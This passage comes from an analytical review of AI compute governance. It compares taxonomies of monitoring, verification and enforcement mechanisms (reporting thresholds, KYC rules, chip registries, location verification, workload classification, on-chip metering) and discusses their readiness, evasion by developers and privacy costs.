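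Allocation disappears partly because of scope. Ansari covers compliance with regulations and treaties, which has little to do with grants of free computing time. Proposals for a pause probably omit allocation for the same reason. Its absence from these schemes is not evidence that governments have stopped using it or that it doesn't count as governance.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms for governing inference into the revised categories of monitoring, verification and enforcement, again with no category for allocation. Verification includes a mechanism with no counterpart in the hardware list: monitoring the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers.

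## Later schemes: by technical function, by who acts, by goal

Sorting instruments by action or by governing capacity doesn't show whether a device exists, who would have to operate it, or which plans depend on it. Later authors built classifications around these questions, each sorting instruments by a different property.

### By technical function and readiness

Ansari wrote a new scheme because policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists had produced most of the literature on governing AI hardware. They discussed kill switches and on-chip meters without asking whether engineers could build them, how much they would cost, how soon they could be ready, or what kind of attack they would have to withstand. They also tended to describe proposals that were barely developed in the same terms as those in daily use. Ansari reviewed work published from 2022 to 2026, merged overlapping proposals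 into 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement, and rated the readiness of each. The verification mechanisms should ideally prove a claim without exposing a developer's secrets.

The ratings adapt technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale for technologies that runs from first idea to routine use. "Currently deployable" covers TRL 7 to 9 and means that functional prototypes or production systems exist. "Near-term" covers TRL 4 to 6 and means that a mechanism needs more engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that require research and development (R&D), at TRL 2 or 3, are plausible but have no working prototype. "Speculative" mechanisms, at TRL 1, are concepts with no clear way to build them. Where sources disagreed, Ansari's rule was to take the more cautious view.

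| Function | Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable |
| Monitoring | Workload classification (recognising AI training from outside signs) | Currently deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion |
| Monitoring | Know-your-customer (KYC) rules (providers must establish who their customers are) | Near-term |
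| Monitoring | Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Monitoring | On-chip metering (counting a chip's operations) | Requires R&D |
| Monitoring | Chip location tracking | Near-term in software; requires R&D if built into hardware |
| Monitoring | Chip registry and supply chain tracking | Currently deployable for analysing trade data; near-term for a registry |
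| Verification | Workload attestation by trusted execution environments (protected areas of a chip) | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Cryptographic proof of training | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Claims backed by FlexHEGs (supervising processors sealed in with AI chips) | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Remote attestation through cryptographic licences | Near-term on existing commercial technology; requires R&D to resist determined attackers |
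| Verification | Multiparty control of training runs | Speculative |
| Verification | Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Enforcement | Cloud companies' control of access | Currently deployable |
| Enforcement | Networking limits | Near-term as outside limits on cluster size; speculative inside chips |
| Enforcement | Off-switches in chips | Requires R&D |
| Enforcement | Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
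| Enforcement | Export controls | Currently deployable |
| Enforcement | Compute licensing and registration | Currently deployable for reporting; requires R&D if hardware enforces it |
| Enforcement | Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Currently deployable for monitoring and equipment restrictions; near-term for full production controls |

Nine of the 20 measures are usable in some form today. Four of these monitor compute, four enforce rules, and one, physical inspection, is for verification. The four enforcement measures are cloud companies' control over accounts, export controls, reporting duties tied to licensing, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment, none of which requires changing a chip. Every enforcement device inside the chip is still at the research stage or earlier. Sorting measures into monitoring, restriction and promotion obscures this difference, because an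 export ban and an off-switch both count as restriction.

Readiness also depends on who is trying to cheat. Workload classification works when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their training runs. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary. A company trying to avoid costs would mostly look for weaknesses in software, which existing defences can handle in principle. A well-funded non-state group might attack selected chips physically, for example by measuring their power use to extract a secret key. A state's laboratories could take individual chips apart, but not thousands of them, so the greater danger is that the state plants a back door during design or manufacture. Ansari concludes that governance hardware can be breakable as long as cheating costs companies and non-state groups more than complying, and a state's tampering leaves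 evidence that inspectors can find.

Ansari gives remote disabling two ratings because other states are likely to object, which makes it politically speculative. Technology readiness levels, however, measure only engineering progress. Ansari also applies the political test unevenly. Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable without qualification, although a state that objects to a foreign off-switch might also object to foreign inspectors in its data centres.

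### Matching mechanisms to settings

Ansari then asks which mechanisms suit four settings: domestic regulation, an agreement between two countries, a multilateral treaty with an inspection body, and self-regulation by industry.

A domestic regulator can give orders to the companies in its territory, so it can mostly use existing tools. Ansari recommends cloud records, workload classification, KYC rules, workload attestation and compute licensing, and describes all five as deployable or near-term. That description contradicts the rating of workload attestation as still requiring R&D. The other four would support a working system of reports and licences, but that system would not reach compute in other countries.

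For two rival countries, Ansari favours chip location tracking, remote attestation, export controls and controls on chipmaking equipment, because neither country can give orders to the other's companies or trusts the other's assurances. Remote disabling also scores well because it would let an exporter keep some leverage after selling the chip. Self-regulation has the fewest options. Companies can adopt cloud records, access controls, workload attestation and internal licensing policies on their own, but are unlikely to adopt anything that requires new chips or coordination between competitors.

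Ansari's main finding, drawn from the treaty setting, is that the agreements with the highest stakes need the least mature mechanisms. On-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEGs and off-switches all suit a treaty but still require R&D. Multiparty control, the most speculative mechanism on the list, would also be used mainly in treaties.

The gap is narrower than this suggests. Ansari also considers physical inspection, controls on chipmaking equipment, power monitoring and chip registries well suited to a treaty, because they resemble the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. All four are usable now or in the near term. With them, inspectors could count a country's declared chips and look for hidden ones, but they couldn't establish how much computation went into a particular model. A treaty limiting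 the number of chips is therefore much closer to being enforceable than one limiting the size of training runs.

Developing the missing mechanisms might take too long. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Governments can insist on such features only while a few manufacturers make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari sketches scenarios in which that leverage erodes by about 2032 or about 2036. Work that began in 2026 would finish between roughly 2031 and 2034, which is before the later date but before the earlier one only if development goes quickly. Ansari advises legislators to fund the research rather than pass laws that assume it has succeeded.

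Ansari assigned the ratings without a panel of experts, and acknowledges that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. The list omits promotion, which matters most for treaties, because access to compute could give countries a reason to sign. Ansari mentions other researchers' proposal for an international body that would share access to AI, much as the IAEA's fuel bank supplies nuclear fuel, but the taxonomy has no category for what such a body would do. The taxonomy also covers mostly training, and Ansari later wrote the inference taxonomy to fill that gap.

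### By who acts

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and seven co-authors give compute providers four roles, using airlines as a precedent. Airlines must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board people who break certain rules. The paper defines a compute provider as any firm that makes large-scale computing available for AI, including a technology company that runs data centres only for itself.

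| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, data and facilities from theft and attack | Feasible against opportunists, but not against persistent experts with ample resources |
| Record keeper | Keeps general information about customers and their compute use | Highly feasible |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities, activities and claims | Feasible or likely feasible for identity, type of work and amount of compute, but not for details such as the training data |
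| Enforcer | Limits or denies access to customers who don't comply | Highly feasible for whole accounts, but not yet for individual models |

In both "but not" cases for verifiers and enforcers, the obstacle is that a provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to learn what data went into a model or which model is running.

Verifying requires a provider to be more active than keeping records does. Its ordinary records might show that a customer used a large amount of compute in March. If the customer says it trained several small models rather than one large model subject to reporting, the provider acts as a verifier when it checks that claim against the pattern of use.

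Heim and his co-authors also distinguish keeping records from reporting them to the government. A provider might hold its records privately and release them only in response to a warrant or a suspected violation, while a law might require the provider to report very large training runs immediately. Both count as monitoring, or visibility, in the general schemes. A customer worried about trade secrets, or a citizen worried about state surveillance, may care more about who holds the information than about whether it is collected.

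They also insist on separating verification from enforcement. A provider may have to cut off a customer because of police intelligence that its own checks could never have produced. A provider that discovers a violation may report it, slow the customer's work or stop a single task instead of closing the account. A legislator can therefore assign one role without the other. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, would have required providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and his co-authors proposed extending this record-keeping to domestic customers who use very large amounts of compute, then adding verification and enforcement.

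Security is the only role without a clear place in the general schemes. A thief who copies a trained model gets the result of a huge training run without needing the chips, so export controls and licensing rules can fail because of one poorly protected server. Compute providers already guard their buildings and networks, and one provider's defences can protect several AI companies.

The scheme works less well for the largest technology companies. An intermediary is useful to a regulator because it is partly independent of both the regulator and the developer, but Google and Meta develop AI in data centres they own. Heim and his co-authors apply the roles to such companies so that they can't escape the rules by calling their computing internal. The company then has to check and punish itself, so an outside auditor would have to provide the independence.

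Sorting by provider role also leaves out what other actors do, such as a chipmaker building a location tracker into its chips, a customs officer stopping a shipment, or a ministry paying for university computing. Heim and his co-authors present the provider roles as a conceptual model rather than a complete policy, and they leave the legal questions of applying the model across borders to later research.

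### By goal: a halt or a pause

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California want governments to be able to jointly halt dangerous AI development and use, and they work back from that goal to the tools it would require. They list 35 interventions in six groups: locating chips, controlling chip manufacturing, monitoring compute, monitoring AI projects by other means, limiting the spread of models and methods, and overseeing research.

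Only the first three groups, with 18 interventions, deal with computing hardware and its use. The other 17 interventions include whistleblower protection, independent tests of AI models, security for model weights (a trained model's parameters) and bans on certain kinds of research. Barnett and colleagues think most plans for a halt would also need measures outside compute. A taxonomy limited to compute can't show that need, though it can show which of its categories a plan has left empty.

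Barnett and colleagues also ask whether each intervention helps to restrict training, inference or post-training (the adjustments developers make to a model after its main training run). This division is useful because the right tools depend on how far AI has advanced. If developers have already trained dangerous models, limits on new training runs do little about them, so authorities have to control inference instead.

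Finally, they judge whether five plans for a halt would require each intervention, might require it, or would only benefit from it. The plans need very different tools. In the "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after AI has become very advanced and caused serious harm. They would need to monitor compute worldwide, limit training, perhaps restrict existing models, keep the best models from spreading and ban some research. A "Chip Production Moratorium" would stop factories from making new AI chips. Rival states could verify this themselves, because satellite images and electricity use can show whether a chip factory has shut down.

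Barnett and colleagues say that an early moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even if governments left existing chips and research alone. This claim is hard to reconcile with their warning that unmonitored compute becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. A moratorium would freeze the number of chips, but researchers would keep finding ways to do more with them.

The readiness ratings from Barnett and colleagues offer a partial check on Ansari's. They rate 15 of the 35 interventions as high readiness, meaning they face no technical hurdles; 12 as medium, meaning they need significant effort; and eight as low, meaning they lack even a functional prototype. Both schemes list physical inspections as ready and on-chip controls as far from ready. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues in support of both judgements.

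The two schemes seem to differ on how ready chip tracking is. Barnett and colleagues put hardware-enabled location tracking at low readiness, while Ansari calls a software version near-term, citing a study that found it would be feasible and fairly cheap on existing types of chip. They may have different devices in mind. Either way, a legislator who relied on only one of the schemes would think the question more settled than it is.

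A high rating can also mislead because it does not cover whether a measure would be lawful, acceptable or wise. Barnett and colleagues give high ratings to espionage and to tracking the movements of key researchers because neither requires new technology. They do recognise that a halt would greatly expand international government authority over AI, but argue that regulating dangerous systems after their release would require still more intrusion.

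*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and seven co-authors, has the narrower goal of creating a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training models with more than a set amount of compute. Most of its mechanisms come from earlier work at MIRI, so the two schemes were not developed independently.

One scheme groups eleven mechanisms by the point at which an authority would intervene. The five technical mechanisms build limits into hardware: FlexHEGs, caps on a chip's total FLOP, licences that chips must renew, limits on how many chips can work together, and model locking, which makes a trained model unusable without a decryption key. Four traceability mechanisms track chipmaking materials, chip production, finished chips and customers. The two regulatory mechanisms are export controls and production quotas.

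Every mechanism in these groups needs the full tripod of governance, enforcement and verification. Al Ramiah and her co-authors compare this to tax collection, in which governments write a tax code, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors examine the accounts. Under production quotas, countries would agree on how many advanced chips each could make. Regulators would license manufacturers and could revoke the licence of any that exceeded its share. Inspectors would compare manufacturers' records with factory output and shipping data.

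In the pause scheme, every instrument therefore needs verification, whereas in Ansari's taxonomy verification is a category that contains only some instruments. The pause scheme is better for finding gaps in a single policy. For example, a legislator can take a proposed quota and ask who sets it, who enforces it and who checks the figures. Ansari's taxonomy is better for identifying which verification methods engineers have yet to develop.

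The boundaries between intervention points are less clear. Al Ramiah and her co-authors write that traceability mechanisms do not impose restrictions directly. They place KYC rules in this group, despite the rules' regulatory origins, because their main purpose is to make customers visible. Yet the rules they propose would require cloud companies to deny large amounts of compute to unverified customers, which is a direct restriction. In their tax comparison, they treat the same identity checks as a form of enforcement.

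Both goal-based schemes leave out promotion, which is reasonable for a halt but makes them poor guides to compute policy as a whole. Neither would include a computing grant to a hospital, although such a grant could help governments preserve the benefits of AI during a halt, which Barnett and colleagues say the halt's designers must consider.

### By the form of government action

The *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, published by the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in October 2025, again includes promotion. GNI brings together technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics to protect free expression and privacy. The brief divides government action into five types and applies them to three stages of AI: infrastructure, development and deployment. Most compute instruments belong in the infrastructure row of the resulting grid.

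| Type of action | Meaning | Example from AI infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard governance | Binding laws, regulations and court measures | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Soft governance | Non-binding standards, guidelines and principles | Britain's AI Growth Zones, meant to speed up data-centre building |
| Investment | Public resources, or efforts to direct private investment | Canada's fund to help pay for access to computing |
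| Procurement and usage | Conditions on what the government buys and how it uses AI | Chinese and Russian rules favouring local chips in state purchases |
| Diffuse and informal | General policies that affect AI indirectly, and informal pressure | A Singaporean minister's statement about American export controls |

GNI's grid separates informal action from law, a distinction the three verbs do not make. After allegations that traders were sending restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore to China, a Singaporean minister said that the country had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Companies there were still expected to take them into account where relevant. Under the three verbs, both that expectation and an American ban that carries criminal penalties would count as restriction. The difference matters to a company deciding whether it may refuse, and to anyone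 who wants to challenge the policy in court. GNI also warns that informal action is often less transparent than law.

Procurement is another useful addition because the general schemes don't list the government's role as a customer separately. A government that buys large amounts of computing can change the market by favouring certain chips, without banning others or subsidising anyone.

Sorting by legal form groups together instruments with different effects. Hard governance of infrastructure includes export bans, which restrict access to chips, proposed laws on chip tracking, which would mainly provide information, and rules requiring companies to use locally made components, which may be meant to promote a domestic industry. The grid alone doesn't show whether a country with many binding rules is monitoring compute, restricting it or building up its own supply.

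The line between soft and informal action is also uncertain. GNI's discussion of soft governance includes informal pressure on Chinese companies to buy domestic AI chips, but GNI also gives this kind of pressure as an example of informal intervention. The infrastructure row extends beyond compute to data, energy, scientific knowledge and the working conditions of people in Kenya who prepare data for AI.

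GNI's grid covers only government actions because it is meant to judge them against human rights law. It therefore excludes a cloud company's decision to disconnect a customer under its own terms of service.

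## Monitoring instruments, and whether verification is a separate category

Monitoring instruments range from an analyst reading company announcements to a circuit that counts every operation a chip performs. Researchers disagree about whether checking information about compute belongs in the same category as collecting it, and the answer depends partly on how each instrument works.

### Estimates and reporting thresholds

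Estimates from public information work well when a developer publishes its figures, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, and badly when analysts have to rely on second-hand reports, as with GPT-4. They can't work at all for a model that its developer keeps secret.

Reporting rules put the burden on the developer instead. Most use a compute threshold, a quantity of compute above which a legal duty or extra scrutiny applies. Thresholds are easy to write into law, but researchers dispute how well they track risk.

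| Rule | Threshold | Who reports what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations for a training run; 10^20 operations per second for a cluster | Companies told the federal government about large runs and clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for a model | Developers notify the European Commission | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
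| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations for a model | Developers publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations for a model | Similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The American order applied to clusters as well as training runs. A cluster counted if it could perform 10^20 operations per second and its machines were networked at more than 100 gigabits per second. That is about 101,000 H100s at peak speed. At the utilisation Meta achieved, such a cluster would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Meta's 16,384 chips could do the same work in about six months without counting as a large cluster, so each threshold covered cases that the other missed.

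President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. Ansari attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but that order came three days later and told officials to review actions taken under the revoked order. Ansari also takes the episode as evidence that governments can run a reporting system based on compute. This evidence is modest because the order lasted less than 15 months and nobody tested the reporting system against a company that wanted to deceive the government.

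Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute or learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the total includes compute for the main training run, later adjustments to the model and generating synthetic training data. The developer may estimate the total from the hardware used or from the size of the model and its data, provided it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the original developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

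In California and New York, the threshold mainly determines which developers must publish safety plans and report incidents. Neither state has its own count of developers' training compute. Congress may also affect both laws. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a draft federal bill of November 2026 would set minimum safeguards while generally letting states enforce laws that are at least as protective.

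### Customers, chips and locations

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for AI compute, like those banks follow. As Ansari summarises the proposal, before renting out a large amount of compute, a cloud provider would find out who owns and runs the customer's business and what the customer wants the chips for. It would then keep a running total of the customer's chip-hours, with warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold.

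A customer can evade this system by dividing the work between providers. At Meta's speed of 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. If every provider sets its warning at half that amount, a customer who rents equal shares from three of them uses about 23 million chip-hours at each and triggers no warning. The providers would have to pool their records or send them to a regulator for the run to be detected.

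American export rules already require something like know-your-customer (KYC) checks from some foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, according to Kasanmascheff, an operator may need a licence if it starts using certain chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. To comply, the operator has to know where its customers are headquartered. But KYC rules cover only rented compute, because a company that trains a model in its own data centre, as Meta did, has no customer to identify.

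A chip registry would cover both cases by recording who owns each AI chip from manufacture to destruction. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could build one. An international body would monitor production lines at chip factories, fewer than two dozen of which could then make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. It would track the silicon wafers to the plants that cut and package them, and make the last recorded holder responsible for any that disappeared. When a finished chip reached its buyer, the body would record the chip's unique number under the buyer's name. Owners would report later sales and losses.

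Even a complete registry would not show how the chips were being used. Registering older chips would also be hard, since manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023 and governments may be unable to find them all. Customs data is a cruder substitute that is already available. Ansari cites research that uses it to spot suspicious flows of chips through third countries.

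Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner claims. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that relies on trusted "landmark" servers. Suppose an exporter sells a chip for use in Malaysia. A landmark server at a known place nearby sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies, using a secret key to prove its identity. The server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because network delays can make a nearby chip look distant.

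Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, and that setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip and uses it to answer from elsewhere. It also can't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent one that really is in Malaysia.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025 to curb the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, but news reports disagreed about what it required. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relied on a congressional committee's press release, the bill mandated location verification.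 ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) described a lighter measure that accepted some existing business practices instead of forcing companies to install location tracking.

By November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to put it in the final text, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that advanced chips sent abroad would need "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The "or" could matter a great deal, because a timed signal proves roughly where a chip is, while an inventory might be only a list that the data centre's owner keeps.

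An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to install tracking software. According to Eastland, the software can locate processors for American government audits.

### What the chips are doing

Workload classification relies on signs such as a chip's power use and memory traffic. A regulator benefits most from learning whether the chip is training a model.

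Both *Governing Through the Cloud* and Ansari cite an accuracy of 95 per cent across ten model architectures, which Ansari describes as success in identifying AI training. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, by Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022). They took 3,430 jobs from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and tested whether software could tell which model each job involved. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) lists ten models in this labelled data. Every job was a deep-learning job, so the test couldn't show how well software separates AI from other computing, such as weather forecasting. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that the result may not apply to the largest AI workloads.

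In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia processor and recorded nine built-in signals every second. Software that had learned from these recordings distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. The jobs included 421 training runs that the researchers had disguised, which helps fill the gap in testing that Ansari had noted two months earlier. The software usually recognised kinds of disguise that were absent from the recordings it had learned from. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent against the hardest disguises, which the researchers had designed with knowledge of how an earlier version worked.

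Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms if training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's software caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of everything else. If 100 out of 10,000 readings came from training, it would correctly flag 99 of them and wrongly flag about 300 others. A single alarm would therefore be weak evidence of training, but an inspector could look again at chips that kept setting off the alarm.

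The H100 already has counters suitable for on-chip metering, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to change the reading. One proposal would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. According to Ansari, the blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. FlexHEGs, the sealed supervising processors, could also do the metering.

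Even a perfect meter would give only the total compute for one chip. That chip might have worked on several models, and a large training run uses thousands of chips, so measuring the compute behind a model would also require someone to establish which readings belonged together.

### A worked example

Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the European threshold but 38 per cent of the American thresholds. The cluster's peak speed was about 16 per cent of the level in the revoked executive order. A developer that repeated the run today and released the model in Europe would have to notify the Commission. The two weeks for giving notice would start before the run passed 10^25 FLOP on its 18th day, because the developer would know from its plans that the run would cross the threshold.

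Now suppose the developer says nothing and trains the model on 16,384 rented H100s. The table assumes that each instrument exists and works as its designers intend.

| Instrument | What it would reveal | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Perhaps a large new data centre | Whether anyone trained a model there |
| Reporting duty | Nothing, because the developer is breaking the rule | The whole run |
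| KYC and billing records | The customer's identity and about 29 million chip-hours | Whether the customer was training a model |
| Chip registry | Who owns the 16,384 chips | Who is renting them, and why |
| Location verification | The region where the chips are | Who is renting them, and why |
| Workload classification | That the chips are training something | How many models, and of what size |
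| On-chip metering | About 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP on each chip | Whether all the chips worked on one model |

Billing records come closest to settling the legal question. At a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent, 29 million chip-hours correspond to between 3.1 and 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That whole range lies above the European threshold and below the American ones, so the regulator wouldn't need the exact utilisation. It would still need workload classification to rule out inference, and some way to show that the customer had trained one large model rather than several small ones. If the developer owned the data centre, however, it would keep the records itself.

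### Receiving a report and proving it

Sastry and colleagues put both receiving information and checking it in their visibility category. This is reasonable because both help officials find out what is happening, and because the reliability of information varies by degrees. An audited report is more reliable than an unaudited one, and a surprise inspection may be more reliable still. The same official might also do both tasks, working from the same files.

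Ansari separates monitoring from verification because existing laws rely on developers' self-reported figures. Neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has declared all its runs. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models, but the documents come from the developer. Such powers may be enough for overseeing a company that fears whistleblowers and courts, but they offer much less assurance to a government that suspects a rival state.

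The case for making verification a separate category is strongest if proving a claim requires different equipment from receiving it. A separate category would add little if proving the claim only required more staff.

A developer can report its training compute to a regulator by email, but proving the figure under Shavit's scheme would require changes to the chips, the data centres and the supply chain. Software built into each chip would pause it at random moments and copy the part of the model in its memory. The software would then calculate a hash (a short digital fingerprint that in practice matches only that data) and store it where the chip's owner couldn't alter it. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including its settings, its data and copies of the model from different stages.

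Inspectors would later choose chips at random from the registry, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the transcript of the run it came from. The inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of training to check that the transcript was genuine. They could then see how much compute and what data the run had used.

They would not have to inspect every chip. For a single monitoring period, Shavit's formula for the number of inspections comes to:

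s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × T)))

Here s is the number of chips to inspect, p is the desired chance of catching the run, and q is the share of the owner's chips that took part in it. Each chip makes f copies a day on average, and the period lasts T days. Suppose the secret run in the example used 16,384 of an owner's 100,000 chips. With one copy every ten days and a period of 30 days, 95 per cent of the participating chips would hold evidence, which is 15.6 per cent of all the owner's chips. Inspecting 14 chips would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that holds evidence. If the 16,384 chips were hidden among 10 million, the same chance would require 1,478 inspections.

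A copy would prove a breach only if it was made after the run passed the legal limit, but this run would continue for seven weeks after passing 10^25 FLOP. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could catch runs of about 10^25 FLOP in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The scheme is a design with large gaps. No known method of checking transcripts is both efficient and provably secure against forgery. The chip's software also can't reliably tell AI training from other kinds of computing, so Shavit expects owners would have to keep some chips outside the scheme. A regulator who only receives reports doesn't face these engineering problems.

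Rahman and Tajdari's work offers a cleaner test, because the same classification software can serve two regulators, and how hard it is to prove a claim depends on who might be lying. A cloud company checking its tenants can run the software and trust the readings, since it controls the machines that supply them. A government checking the data centre's owner can't trust those readings, because the owner could invent them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that the government would need: readings that the owner can't alter, signed messages to carry them to the inspector, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. All three depend on secure hardware.

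Inspectors could also measure a chip's electrical current from outside instead of relying on its own sensors. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The owner can't forge the readings through software, but the inspector needs physical access and probably a permanent presence on site. The experiment also covered a single processor rather than the thousands in a data centre.

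A meter for the whole building would be more practical. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method to follow this rhythm even as it drifts. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs from a full day's recording. In small experiments, disguised training needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute for the same result.

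These figures come from simulated power data, so the method still needs a trial in a real data centre. Other equipment with a similar pattern of power use can also set off the alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a more thorough device, a network tap that records random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips. Inspectors would compare these samples with the operator's declared code. Taps on the connections between servers would be easier to install than taps on individual chips, but would record less.

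Proving a claim therefore often requires equipment that isn't needed to receive it, but the instruments still don't divide neatly into two groups. Ansari lists workload classification and location tracking under monitoring, although both can expose a false claim. A cloud company's billing records are independent evidence about its customers, but only a self-report about its own AI work. Verification is therefore more useful as a test for every monitoring instrument than as a separate category. A legislator can ask who controls the reading and whether that party has a reason to falsify it. The proposed Chip Security Act would allow either a timed signal or an owner's inventory, but this test would distinguish between them.

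### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Closer monitoring can expose people and companies that have done nothing wrong. Sastry and colleagues warn of threats to personal privacy and leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information. A KYC file names a company's owners and describes its plans, and a rival could learn from a registry how many chips a country has. Developers also have good reason to keep their training data and methods secret. Inspectors could leak these secrets or, in an international scheme, pass them to their own country's companies.

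One reply is to exempt small-scale computing. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding it from compute governance, along with computing unrelated to AI. Shavit, whose scheme covers only specialised data-centre chips, accepts that people can do serious harm with small models but argues that enforcing rules on personal computers would require unacceptable surveillance of private citizens.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests exempting data centres whose chips are too few or too weak for a large training run. It also warns that developers may learn to combine many small clusters. The exemption could then become a loophole. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are at most about a fortieth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B,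 but officials would have to review the exemption as the methods improved.

Inspectors can also collect information that answers their question and reveals little else. Rahman and Tajdari use signals such as power, temperature and memory use, but not the model or its data. In Shavit's scheme, the developer keeps its transcripts and at first gives inspectors only hashes of them. It later opens the transcripts inside a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster runs the checks and reports whether the developer passed. Shavit admits that maintaining such clusters could be difficult. The developer would also have to store copies of its models until the inspection, each of which could take up terabytes.

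Physical measurements can reveal more than they seem to. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered the structure and parameters of AI models from signals the hardware emitted. Their own probe takes 10 million readings a second, but the software worked almost as well with one in every 256. The building-wide meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated needs only two readings a second. To limit what is revealed, governments could agree on a meter too slow to detect much beyond the repeating pattern of training.

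Network taps raise the hardest privacy problem because they would record samples of the data itself, which could include customers' conversations with a chatbot. A treaty that relied on them would need a facility like Shavit's trusted cluster to analyse the samples, and both sides would have to agree on who built it.

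## Restriction instruments, and whether enforcement is a separate category

The most important restrictions in force are American export controls, which first covered AI chips and the machines that make them and now also cover chips that customers use remotely. Researchers have also proposed building limits into the chips themselves. Some restrictions apply to a whole group, such as every company based in China, while others apply after someone breaks a rule. This difference is the main reason to treat enforcement as a separate category.

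### How a rule identifies an advanced chip

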